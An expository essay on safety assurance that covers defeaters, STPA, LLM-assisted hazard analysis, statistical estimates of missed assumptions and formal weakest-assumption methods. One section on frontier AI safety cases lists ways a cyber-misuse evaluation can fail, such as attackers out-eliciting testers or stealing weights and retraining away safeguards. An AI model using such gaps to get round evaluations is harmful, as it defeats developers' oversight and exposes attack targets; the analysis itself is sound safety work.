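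A record of each defeater is worth keeping, whatever the team decides about it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format with fields for the reason behind each defeater, its possible impact, and the assumptions people made when they judged it. If a team dismissed the bubble because the pump was only for hospital use, a later team could see from the card that they need to reopen the question when the company starts selling pumps for home use.

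Bloomfield and colleagues report some disagreement about whether the people who approve a system should see its old defeaters. One of their colleagues says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Showing them seems better for finding unstated assumptions, because a reviewer who sees only the finished argument can't tell whether its authors considered air pressure and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

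### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers build the whole assurance case by eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe, list the reasons why it might be, and try to refute them all. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Supporters of the method hope that looking for faults will make engineers less likely to notice only the evidence that the system is safe.

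Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has just installed a light. The light is faulty if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, so the electrician rules out each one. But a defeater to this argument is that a part could work today and fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb will last, because it is an LED, but has no such evidence for the switch or the wiring. The doubt therefore remains, and the claim that "the light is OK" has to be replaced by one about how long the light will keep working.

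The original claim lacked a time period, as safety claims often do. TCAS's designers avoided this omission by stating that their limit on traffic density would hold for 20 years.

Eliminative argumentation has the same weak point as a positive case. If the list of reasons to doubt that the light is safe is incomplete, refuting every reason on it doesn't show that the light is safe. The method may help people think of more reasons, but they can still miss some.

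### What an "indefeasible" case claims

Assurance 2.0 aims for an indefeasible case, which means that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. By this standard, a team can stop looking for doubts once it has dealt with all the reasonable ones and is confident that no credible doubt remains (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*).

Indefeasibility doesn't require certainty. Engineers might design a spacecraft to survive two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission. A third fault is still possible, but the case can be indefeasible if the team has considered that possibility, estimated the risk and consciously accepted it.

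In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts "that we do not know about". A strict reading rules out indefeasibility for almost every real system, because there may always be such doubts. They later concede that a judgment of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, which "can never be declared perfect". Graydon similarly points out that even a machine-checked formal proof may be wrong if the checker is faulty.

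They would probably rely on the word "credible" in their reply, but credibility is also a judgment, usually made by people who have spent years with the design. Before the Warsaw accident, an engineer might reasonably have dismissed the idea that an airliner could roll along a runway for nine seconds with its weight on one leg.

The standard is still useful as an instruction to keep looking for doubts. When a finished case is called "indefeasible", it is safer to take the word to mean that the team has dealt with every doubt it thought of and found credible.

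### Language models as critics

Engineers can overlook reasons to doubt their own designs, so researchers have asked language models to suggest some. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of one such tool. In the first, three reviewers assessed 171 of these reasons, called defeaters, that a model had written for two industrial assurance cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam.

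Each defeater had to include a problem, its location in the argument, and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three, and about 5% could not be repaired. Some exposed assumptions. For example, one defeater was that part of the collider's argument relied solely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumed its warnings would always come in time.

In the second evaluation, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases and added about 32% of its defeaters to their cases. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed (about 23% and about 30%, respectively). That is a good reason to use both, although eight people is a small sample. Adding a defeater also shows only that the practitioners thought the doubt was worth recording, not that it led them to a real flaw.

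It is harder than it sounds to say whether a defeater is any good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two expert reviewers' scores for the same set of defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict:

| | What is wrong | Where | Why it matters |
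|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruise control** | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| **Collider** | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

The two expert reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 explanations of why the cruise control defeaters mattered, when chance would have produced about 43 matches. Kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, and both reviewers gave most of these explanations full marks. Even so, reviewers who disagree about which defeaters are well explained may also disagree about which ones to dismiss.

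Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, using defeaters the two reviewers had agreed on. It did well, averaging 0.84 out of 1 on the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy. A program like this can make the scoring more consistent, but it learns what reviewers agree on, and they may agree about a defeater that turns out to be irrelevant.

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) are more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, eight of which tested how well this worked. Many of the tests checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the collider. But the examples were older than the models, so the answers may have been in the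 training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that these uses work.

They also ask what the models should be compared with. If a model has learned common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might help engineers just as much. Even without a model, an ordinary hazard analysis should find some published defeaters, such as a power failure.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of any single defeater, but an engineer who has dismissed 50 bad ones may dismiss the next one too quickly, and a manager may take a short list as a sign that the case is sound.

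The 171 defeaters date from 2024 or earlier. Language models have improved greatly since then, so today's would probably find more defeaters and make fewer mistakes. None of these experiments measured whether engineers who use language models end up with fewer unstated assumptions.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable AI models, but in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that this will be easy. An assurance case gives the reasons why a system is safe, and those reasons normally come from its design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a system based on machine learning may not have the kind of structure that could provide them, and argue that tests alone can't make up for this.

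*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through part of a hypothetical case about people misusing a model for cyberattacks. One step in the case goes from a claim about one thing to a claim about another, and the paper describes a "theory" that might justify that step. A full case would need several such theories, and the paper suggests standardizing any that are useful to several developers or for several versions of a model. Anyone who reused a theory would be assuming that the new model and its users resemble the old ones in every way that matters.

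The paper leaves to later work how a developer can update its confidence in a case after releasing the model. Until the developer does so, its confidence is justified only if attackers and their targets stay roughly as they were at the assessment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that developers need to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life, and presents a GSN diagram that runs from a top-level goal down to evidence from existing AI safety research. Using existing research is fine for an illustration, but a developer that borrowed the argument would be assuming that other people's results apply to its own model. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar problem, in which engineers have validated a testing tool only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed even a little and nobody knows how that affects the tool, Bloomfield and Rushby consider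 the old evidence worthless.

The step from tests to the world is where a cyber misuse case needs the most environment assumptions. Suppose a developer argues that its model gives attackers little help, because it failed a set of hacking tests. This invented argument needs at least the following to be true:

1. Attackers can't get more out of the model than the testers did, even with months to try and tools of their own.
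2. The tests resemble the systems that attackers would target. A hospital may run older software than the test designers imagined.
3. Attackers can reach the model only through the developer's own service. Someone who steals a copy can retrain it and remove its safeguards.
4. Attackers don't combine it with other models, using each for the steps it does best.
5. Targets stay as well defended as they are now.
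6. If attackers do find the model useful, somebody will notice and tell the developer.

The developer can test the first two, at least in part, and can protect its copies of the model. It has much less influence over the fourth and fifth, because they depend on other AI companies and on everyone who runs a computer worth attacking. In GSN, it could state both as assumptions and do nothing more. Assurance 2.0 would require a written justification, which could be out of date as soon as a competitor releases a new model. So each also needs an entry in the assumption register that lists competitors' releases as a signpost and records, in advance, what the developer will do when one appears.

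## Checking how much an analysis has missed

An assumption register lists only what the analysts found, but a reviewer judging whether it is good enough also needs some idea of what they missed. The reviewer can compare the register with independent evidence, such as another method's results, another team's list, or an accident that the analysts didn't know about. The reviewer can also use two statistical methods to estimate what nobody has found yet.

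### Comparing STPA with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. They claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more. The extra scenarios often involved software, or accidents in which nothing failed. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

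They support this with a footnote that refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. Other writers now repeat the claim and cite the handbook as their source. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is one example.

The most informative test is a blind one. The organizers choose a system that has had an accident, keep the accident secret from the analysts, and check whose analysis includes the cause. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, ran such a test on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists the test among the applications of his formal version of STPA. Leveson and Thomas say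 that only STPA found the cause in some cases where the analysts didn't know about the accident. EPRI's test is presumably one of these cases.

This is good evidence that STPA can find things other methods miss, but one accident can't show how much a method finds overall. The choice of accident matters, because methods that look for failures are at a disadvantage if no part failed. The length of each list matters too, because an analyst who lists 800 scenarios is more likely to include the right one than an analyst who lists 80, but the plant's engineers then have to notice it in a much longer list.

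EPRI's researchers found that no single method suited the complexities of digital control systems, a more modest conclusion than the handbook's. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

Two other nuclear studies each support part of the handbook's claim. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned STPA and used it to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. At the Loviisa plant in Finland, an STPA of the backup cooling for the refuelling pool identified all the hazard scenarios that FMEA, human reliability analysis and other techniques had found. The Loviisa study is the more direct test of whether STPA finds everything the older methods find, provided its analysts didn't have the older list in mind. A 2014 review by Teikari for VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes practical experience with STPA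 as very positive.

In a study published in 2019, however, Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a car's collision avoidance system. STPA found more hazards caused by software errors, FMEA found more caused by component failures, and neither method found every hazard. This is only one case study, but it contradicts the claim that STPA always does.

The result is unsurprising because an STPA analyst, unlike an FMEA analyst, considers a broken part only when it could explain an unsafe control action. A team with enough time should probably do both analyses.

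Two methods can also look more alike when the same person applies both than when separate teams do. In Rismani and colleagues' study of a text-to-image product, the lead author did both the STPA and the FMEA, so she could use what she noticed in one when doing the other.

### Trials of structured scenarios

Thomas reports that structured scenarios always revealed something overlooked, and he lists the 14 trials, from 2016 to 2024, on which he bases this. They include nuclear, space, aviation, automotive and software projects. Six are MIT theses or dissertations, and at least 12 involved Thomas or others at MIT. One was a 2024 collaboration with engineers at Google. Thomas gives no counts for any of the trials and mentions no control groups.

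Without a control group, it is hard to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of looking again. Suppose a system has 100 dangerous scenarios, and any competent analysis finds half of those that remain. The first analysis finds 50, and a second finds 25 more, even if it uses the same method. If the second team used a new method, the 25 extra scenarios would look like proof that the new method was better.

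A fairer trial would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours, with only one group using the new procedure. Thomas also says the procedure makes the results depend less on who does the analysis. That would be easy to test by having several teams who have learned the procedure analyze the same system and comparing their results.

### When separate teams study the same system

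Risk analysts have done experiments of this kind with other methods. In the European ASSURANCE project, which ended in 2001, seven teams independently analyzed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by several orders of magnitude, partly because the teams had made different assumptions.

These were differences in estimates, and teams can agree that an accident belongs on the list while disagreeing about how likely it is. But someone who read only one of the seven reports could not have known how much its estimates depended on who wrote it.

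An international study published by the NRC went further and tested analysts' predictions against what people did. The analysts used various methods of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task, to predict how nuclear plant crews would handle emergencies such as a ruptured steam generator tube. Real crews then performed the same tasks in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and an independent group of experts compared the crews' performance with the predictions.

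If each team uses a different method, however, nobody can tell whether a difference in predictions comes from the method or the team. A later American study of nine teams therefore gave several methods to two teams each. Teams that used the same method still often made different predictions.

This is a problem for most comparisons between STPA and older methods. If an STPA team finds more than an FMEA team does, the STPA team may have been better, or may have included somebody who had worked at a similar plant. To tell whether the method made the difference, the organizers would need at least two teams per method, and preferably many more.

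### Language models as analysts

Language models make it easy to repeat an analysis many times. They can also do the most tedious part of STPA. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

With Raeisdanaei and colleagues' open-source software, people do the first two steps, which are to define the losses and hazards and to draw the control diagram. The software then gives all of these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which suggests unsafe control actions and scenarios in batches of 50. An engineer rejects any that don't apply to the system or that the model has made up. In two earlier studies, about half or fewer of a model's suggestions were correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy, and suggest that showing the model the whole diagram helps, whereas one earlier approach gave it a single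 command at a time.

The software was tested on an example from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018. The model had probably seen the example in training, so the results may be better than they would be for a new system.

A bigger limitation is that they measured precision, the share of the suggestions that are correct. A reviewer who wants to know what is missing needs recall, the share of everything there is to find that the analysis found. Suppose a model suggests 50 unsafe control actions and an engineer accepts 45 of them. Precision is 90% however many the system has in all, but recall is 75% if it has 60 and only 10% if it has 450.

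### Why a score of 100% can mean little

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a July 2026 study, describes an STPA tool that prevents one kind of omission. A language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why that type doesn't apply.

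The researchers had the tool analyze its own design, using Claude Opus 4.8. This produced 156 slots, four for each of 39 commands, and the model filled them all, for a score of 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the tool guarantees this result. The score is useful for confirming that no slot was skipped, but the slots come from a control structure that the model drew itself. If the model leaves out a controller, the software creates no slots for it and the score is still 100%.

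Claude Sonnet 4 listed 224 unsafe control actions when it analyzed the same design. Both analyses are complete by this measure, though one is much longer.

A filled slot may also contain very little. Opus didn't mark any of its 156 slots "not applicable", which is a little suspicious because the fourth type didn't apply to the Mars lander's "disable thrusters", and at least one of the 39 commands is probably like that. In another test, a model from DeepSeek gave eight incomplete answers that the tool couldn't use, so the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It kept a record of this that a reviewer could check, but anyone who read only the score would think that somebody had considered those cases.

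Tables made by people have the same weakness. Thomas's 2012 tables for the train door controller covered at most 16 contexts. In his later slides, the same controller has five variables, each of which can also be "unknown", giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts. The later version is better because it includes cases where the controller has no information about whether the train is moving, which is clearly dangerous. But an analyst could fill in either version completely without considering which side the platform is on, because neither has a variable for it.

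Another table in the slides, for a nuclear plant's steam valve, has 16 rows for 16 contexts, but the first and ninth rows are identical. The missing context is the one in which no pipe has broken and the other cooling systems aren't working properly. The duplicate is probably a typing error, but it shows that a table can have the right number of rows and still omit a context.

### How much the models differed

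The researchers also had models from five companies analyze three ordinary systems: a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump, and a drone's automatic landing. All five had the same instructions and used the same tool. The table shows the average for each model. The themes are 21 features of a good analysis that a program looked for by keyword.

| Model | Unsafe control actions per system | Themes found, out of 21 |
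|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 11.7 |

Claude listed four times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o, although the tool made both fill every slot. Most of the difference must come from the diagrams, because a model that draws more controllers and commands gets more slots. Some of it may be padding, since a model can split one command into three. Nobody checked the lists against those of human experts, so the figures don't show how many real dangers each model found or missed. Newer models would probably do better, but a reviewer would still struggle to tell how much they had missed.

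Consistent results don't show how much an analysis has missed either. In three runs on the drone, Gemini listed exactly 72 unsafe control actions each time, about a third of Claude's average of 212.

The results also depend on how people describe the system to the model. The researchers wrote three descriptions of their own tool, with the same components but different amounts of detail. They counted how many of eight known concerns about such tools, such as failing to log what the model did, came up for each description. A pair of OpenAI models raised all eight from the 490-word description, three from the 227-word one, and four from the 66-word one. This matters for finding unstated assumptions because descriptions tend to leave them out.

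The researchers gave two Claude models a description of a different tool, which reviews computer code, and the models raised all eight concerns even though the description left out several of them. This is some evidence that stronger models can fill such gaps, but the models' instructions listed all eight concerns and, for most of them, called for a matching unsafe control action. A better test is to leave out those instructions. Without them, the weaker OpenAI pair raised an average of 4.7 of the eight concerns over three runs on the original tool.

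### Estimating the total from two lists

Comparing two separate lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

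Suppose one team finds 40 assumptions behind a design and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it also found half of all the assumptions that exist, its 30 are half of 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ assumptions and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different assumptions, so about 10 of an estimated 60 remain unseen. With numbers this small, random error alone means the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

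The calculation relies on four premises:

1. The teams work independently. If they talk over lunch, they will share more entries and the estimate will be too low.
2. Each team is equally likely to find any of the assumptions.
3. The system and its surroundings don't change between the two analyses.
4. Somebody correctly works out which entries on the two lists mean the same thing.

If the fourth premise fails, the estimate can change a great deal. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, computer matching by shared words found far fewer pairs of entries than matching by meaning, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. If the person comparing the teams' lists recognized only 10 of the 20 shared assumptions, the estimated total would double to 120.

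The second premise is the most dangerous because it is almost never true. Suppose the design depends on 100 assumptions, and neither team can find 40 of them because they concern companies neither has heard of, like the car rental firm in the ferry example. Of the other 60, the first team finds two thirds (40) and the second finds half (30). If the teams work independently, they should have about 20 in common.

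These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is again 60 assumptions in total, with 10 unseen. But the true number unseen is 50. The two lists can't be used to detect this error, because the calculation only covers assumptions that at least one team had some chance of finding.

The same problem can arise when assumptions are hard, but not impossible, to find. Suppose there are 40 easy ones and 80 hard ones. One team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the other finds 60% and 7.5%. The teams again find 40 and 30 assumptions, with about 20 in common, but the true total is 120.

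The same effect can appear in real data from language models. When four models analyzed the tool's design, the keyword search found 15 of the 21 known themes in Gemini's analysis and 17 in Claude's. The four analyses together also covered only 17, so Claude's included every theme found in Gemini's. Capture-recapture would estimate 15 × 17 / 15 = 17 themes in total, with none unseen, when four were actually missing. Keyword themes are a crude stand-in for assumptions, but the arithmetic would be the same.

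Running one model twice would be even worse. If it gives the same 72 answers both times, the estimate is 72 × 72 / 72 = 72, and the analysis appears to have missed nothing.

It helps to choose teams that are likely to have different blind spots, such as designers for one and maintenance workers or customers for the other. However, this can make the estimate too high. If one team finds mostly software problems and the other finds mostly broken parts, their lists will share few entries. In a safety review, an overestimate is usually better than an underestimate because it encourages people to keep looking. When the teams have similar backgrounds, it is wiser to treat the estimate as a minimum.

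### Estimating the chance of another surprise

The second method uses incidents instead of teams. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a company has used a software agent to pay its invoices for several years and has 200 reports of payments that went wrong. An investigator traces each report to one failed assumption, such as "suppliers deliver what they bill for". Some assumptions come up dozens of times, but 30 of the reports each reveal an assumption that appears in no other report. The Good-Turing estimate is

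30 / 200 = 15%

so the next report has about a 15% chance of revealing a new assumption.

To see why, suppose one report is picked at random and set aside as if it hadn't arrived yet. It would reveal something that isn't in the other 199 only if it is one of the 30, because the company already has another example of what each of the other 170 describes. The chance of that is 30 in 200, or 15%.

The estimate doesn't give the number of assumptions still to find. The 15% could come from a few fairly common problems that happen not to have occurred yet, or from thousands of rare ones. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious each assumption is, although one new assumption might lead to a late payment and another to the theft of a year's profits.

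The main premise is that all the reports, including the next one, are like random draws from the same unchanging pool. Each report also has to be about a separate incident. Suppose 10 of the assumptions each appear twice only because two employees reported the same incident. Counting each incident once leaves 190 incidents and 40 assumptions that appear only once, which raises the estimate to 21%.

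Incidents that nobody reports aren't in the pool. In the insurance example, an estimate based on appeals would not cover patients who never appealed, who may have been refused for different reasons.

A more basic problem is that the environment can change. Suppose the company's suppliers started using AI agents to write their invoices a year ago, and 50 of the 200 reports have arrived since then. If 20 of the 30 one-time assumptions are in those 50 reports, the rate for the past year is 20 / 50 = 40%. The older reports date from when people wrote the invoices, so including them makes the next surprise look much less likely than it is.

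An analyst can detect this by calculating the figure separately for each year. But no calculation from the 200 reports can allow for a change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that next year half of all problems involve a new payment method, and 80% of those reveal something new. Even if the 15% still holds for the other half, the chance that a report reveals something new will be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 80%, or about 48%.

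A team without incident reports could apply the same formula to suggestions from a series of interviews or from repeated runs of a language model. A low figure would then mean that the next interview is unlikely to produce anything new, so the team could reasonably stop interviewing that group of people. However, the figure wouldn't measure how likely the system is to encounter something in use that nobody suggested.

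Anyone who uses the 15% to decide that an analysis is good enough is therefore assuming that next year's payments will go wrong in much the same ways as before. This is another environment assumption, so it belongs in the register too, with new payment methods and changes in how suppliers write their invoices as signposts.

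## Whether the list of assumptions can ever be complete

Statistical estimates start from the idea that a list has gaps. An analyst who says that a list has none, and calls it complete, could mean any of these:

1. Every slot in a template has an entry.
2. The analysis covers every deviation that a formal model of the environment can express.
3. The list contains every assumption that matters in the world.

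Filling every slot in a table is easy, but the full table can still omit the most important danger. Covering everything a model can express is much harder, but computers can do it for small systems. Nobody has a method for listing everything that matters in the world, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will find one, especially where the environment includes institutions.

### Computing the weakest assumption

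Engineers can check a software component by modelling its states and having a computer explore every possible sequence of events. They usually start with an environment that can do anything in any order. If the check finds a failure that looks unrealistic, they add an assumption to rule it out and try again. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) showed how to compute the assumption instead.

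In their example, a program called the writer updates a variable that its environment may also use. Both have access to a lock, which only one of them can hold at a time. The aim is that they never use the variable at the same moment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Combine the writer, the lock and the aim in one model, and mark every state that breaks the aim as an error. Hide the writer's own moves, because the environment can't control them.
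2. Work backwards from the errors. If the writer could get from some state to an error by its own moves alone, mark that state as an error too, because no environment could prevent what follows.
3. Collect the sequences of environment events that can lead to an error. The assumption is that the environment never produces any of them.

Here the result is that the environment must hold the lock whenever it uses the variable. In other cases, the computation may show that the component is safe in every environment or in none.

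Giannakopoulou and colleagues proved that the computed assumption is exact. If T is the component, P is the property it should have and A is the assumption, then for every environment E that interacts with T through the same events,

E ⊨ A if and only if E ∥ T ⊨ P

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with". Any environment that satisfies A keeps the component safe, and any environment that doesn't could make it fail. Logicians call A the weakest assumption because it demands nothing unnecessary.

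The researchers tried this on software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. A developer suspected that one module could break a rule about a shared variable, but couldn't produce a case in which it did. The tool computed that, for the rule to hold, the other modules had to take a lock before reading the variable and keep it until they had cleared the variable. The design of the module that used the variable met this condition. Nobody had to think of the condition first, which is an advantage over every method that relies on brainstorming. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the model, but here the tool produced an assumption with only seven states from a model with 524.

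### A channel that loses and repeats messages

*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) uses weakest assumptions to measure how much unexpected behaviour from its environment a design can tolerate. The measure is the set of environment behaviours that the weakest assumption allows, minus those that engineers expect.

One of their examples is a protocol for sending messages. The sender takes an input item, sends it as a message and waits for an acknowledgement. The receiver outputs the item and acknowledges it. Each message and acknowledgement carries a bit. The required property is that inputs and outputs alternate, so the receiver never outputs an item twice and the sender never takes a new item before the receiver has output the previous one.

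In the simplest version, neither side uses the bit. If the channel delivers a message twice, the receiver outputs the item twice and breaks the property. If the channel delivers an acknowledgement the receiver never sent, the sender takes the next item too early. The weakest assumption is therefore that four events always happen in the same order: the sender sends, the receiver gets the message, the receiver acknowledges, and the sender gets the acknowledgement.

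The channel may still change the bit, because nothing reads it. It could change 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, in a message or an acknowledgement, so the protocol tolerates four classes of deviation. The tool found the same four, which surprised Zhang and colleagues because they had expected such a simple protocol to tolerate none. Losing a message doesn't violate the property either, although the sender then waits forever, because the property forbids wrong outputs but doesn't require any output. The invoice rule similarly allowed an agent that never paid anyone.

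In the alternating bit protocol, the sender marks its first message 0 and keeps sending it until it gets an acknowledgement marked 0, then marks the next message 1. The receiver outputs a message only if it carries the bit that the receiver is waiting for. If the channel loses a message, the sender sends it again. If the channel delivers a message twice, the receiver doesn't output the second copy because it carries the old bit.

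In just over a second, the tool found 107 classes of deviation that this protocol tolerates. The researchers had listed some possible faults in the channel, and these explained 99 of the classes:

| Fault | In messages | In acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 23 | 22 |
| Duplicated | 18 | 14 |
| Bit changed | 8 | 8 |
| Duplicated, then bit changed | 4 | 2 |

The totals are high because the same fault counts separately at each point in the exchange.

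In the other eight classes, the sender gets an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, as might happen if an attacker controlled the channel. Forged acknowledgements weren't on the researchers' list of faults, but the tool found them because "the sender gets an acknowledgement" was already an event in the model. The protocol doesn't tolerate every forgery. If a forged acknowledgement carries the bit the sender is waiting for and arrives before the receiver has the message, the sender moves on and the property fails.

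Suppose a message reads "pay 100" and the channel changes it to "pay 900" but leaves the bit unchanged. The model records only the bit, so both versions are the same event. None of the 107 classes describes this fault, the weakest assumption doesn't forbid it, and the proof remains correct.

An engineer could split the event into "the message arrives intact" and "the message arrives altered", and require each output to match its input. The tool would then consider alteration at every point in the exchange. But somebody has to think of alteration first. The new model would also still have no event for a channel operator who reads the messages and sells them.

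### Safe envelopes

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, ask a similar question about the environment's transitions, the steps in which an event moves it from one state to another. They compute every largest set of extra transitions that a design can tolerate. There can be several such sets because two extra transitions may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

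The number of possibilities is finite but far too large to check one at a time. The model of a perfect channel in the protocol example has 9 states, 8 events and 24 transitions. Each event could lead from any state to any state, so there are 9 × 8 × 9 = 648 possible transitions, 624 of them new. That makes 2⁶²⁴ sets of new transitions, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸. Meira-Góes and colleagues treat the problem as a game against the environment, which lets them skip most of the sets, but their method is still exponential in the worst case.

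One of their case studies is an electronic voting machine. A voter enters the booth, types a password, selects a candidate, presses "vote" and confirms. Some voters leave without confirming, and a corrupt official can then go in, press "back" and change the vote. The model can represent this fraud because the researchers included the official. They had a precedent, since somebody had committed the same fraud in an American election.

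The envelope covers every new transition between states already in the model, but a new law can create a situation for which the model has no state. Suppose a law lets voters send a friend to vote for them. The friend types the same password and presses the same buttons, so a loyal friend and a disloyal one look identical in the model. An engineer could add the friend to the model, but only after hearing about the law.

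### Why a list about the world stays open

The arguments against completeness can be tested on the company whose software agent pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order. Suppose a new finance firm starts buying unpaid invoices from the company's suppliers. A supplier gets most of its money immediately, and the finance firm collects the full amount later. In many countries, a buyer notified of such a sale has to pay the finance firm, and paying the supplier doesn't settle the debt. The agent finds a matching order and pays the supplier, so the company still owes the money.

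The oldest of the arguments comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In the 1970s he wanted to state common-sense knowledge in logic, and found that he couldn't list every condition for even a simple action. You can cross a river in a rowboat if it has oars, the oars aren't broken, and they fit the rowlocks, but someone can always add another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

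McCarthy illustrated it with the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. Someone might suggest walking to a bridge upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge or rule one out. People solve such puzzles by assuming they have been told everything relevant. McCarthy's *Circumscription* proposed a formal rule for reasoning this way, and described its conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones.

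"Paying the supplier settles the debt" has the same kind of conditions. It holds unless the supplier has sold the invoice, a court has frozen the supplier's account, or the supplier is bankrupt and somebody else now collects what it is owed. A lawyer could list more exceptions. Most of them would never matter to this company, and planners could discard those by asking which conditions are load-bearing, but only after thinking of them. McCarthy's argument is convincing about the list as a whole, but it is a much weaker reason to expect planners to miss any particular condition. Plenty of accountants know that suppliers sell invoices, and one of them could have told the company.

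In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned and where each event leads quickly to the next. The combinations may be unfamiliar even when every part is familiar. A list of 100 assumptions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is more than any team will discuss.

In the invoice example, the finance firm might demand its money after the agent has paid the supplier. The agent has a sensible rule against paying twice on one order, so it refuses. The refusal makes things worse, because the finance firm stops buying that supplier's invoices, the supplier can't afford materials, and the company's own factory runs short of parts. However, this chain takes weeks, and somebody could phone the supplier at any point. Perrow's argument is therefore much stronger for a reactor than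 for an accounts department, unless the company removes the delays by letting software handle every step.

McCarthy's and Perrow's arguments allow that a sufficiently careful team might have found the flaw. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that some failures can't be foreseen even in principle. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Engineers rely on theories to decide what to test and what the results mean, and a theory can be wrong even when everyone has good reason to believe it. Downer calls the resulting failures "epistemic accidents". His later book, *Rational Accidents*, attributes such undetectable errors to the inherent limits of engineering tests and models.

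The example is open to dispute, because the official American investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. Both accounts could be partly right, since better inspections might have saved the aircraft even if engineers were wrong about how such damage spreads.

Downer's argument fits the invoice example poorly. When the company built its agent, the belief that paying the supplier settles the debt was true of its suppliers, but it became false when the finance firm arrived.

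Institutions can also invent new kinds of action. A radio channel can lose, repeat, delay or alter a message, and physics limits what else it can do, but nothing limits a legislature or a start-up in the same way. For example, people can sell an invoice only because the law recognizes the sale, and no analyst could have included such sales in a model before people invented them.

Something similar happened with OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets people give one online service access to their account on another. Its designers built it for websites. Kang points out in *Robustness Analysis for Secure Software Design* that OAuth became vulnerable to new attacks when developers reused it in mobile apps, which put a new intermediary between the user and the service.

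This seems the strongest argument against a complete list, because it holds however good the analysts are. But new kinds of action are rarely secret. Legislatures publish bills, and a finance firm that wants customers has to advertise. The company couldn't have listed the finance firm before it existed, but it could have asked its suppliers every few months whether the way they get paid had changed.

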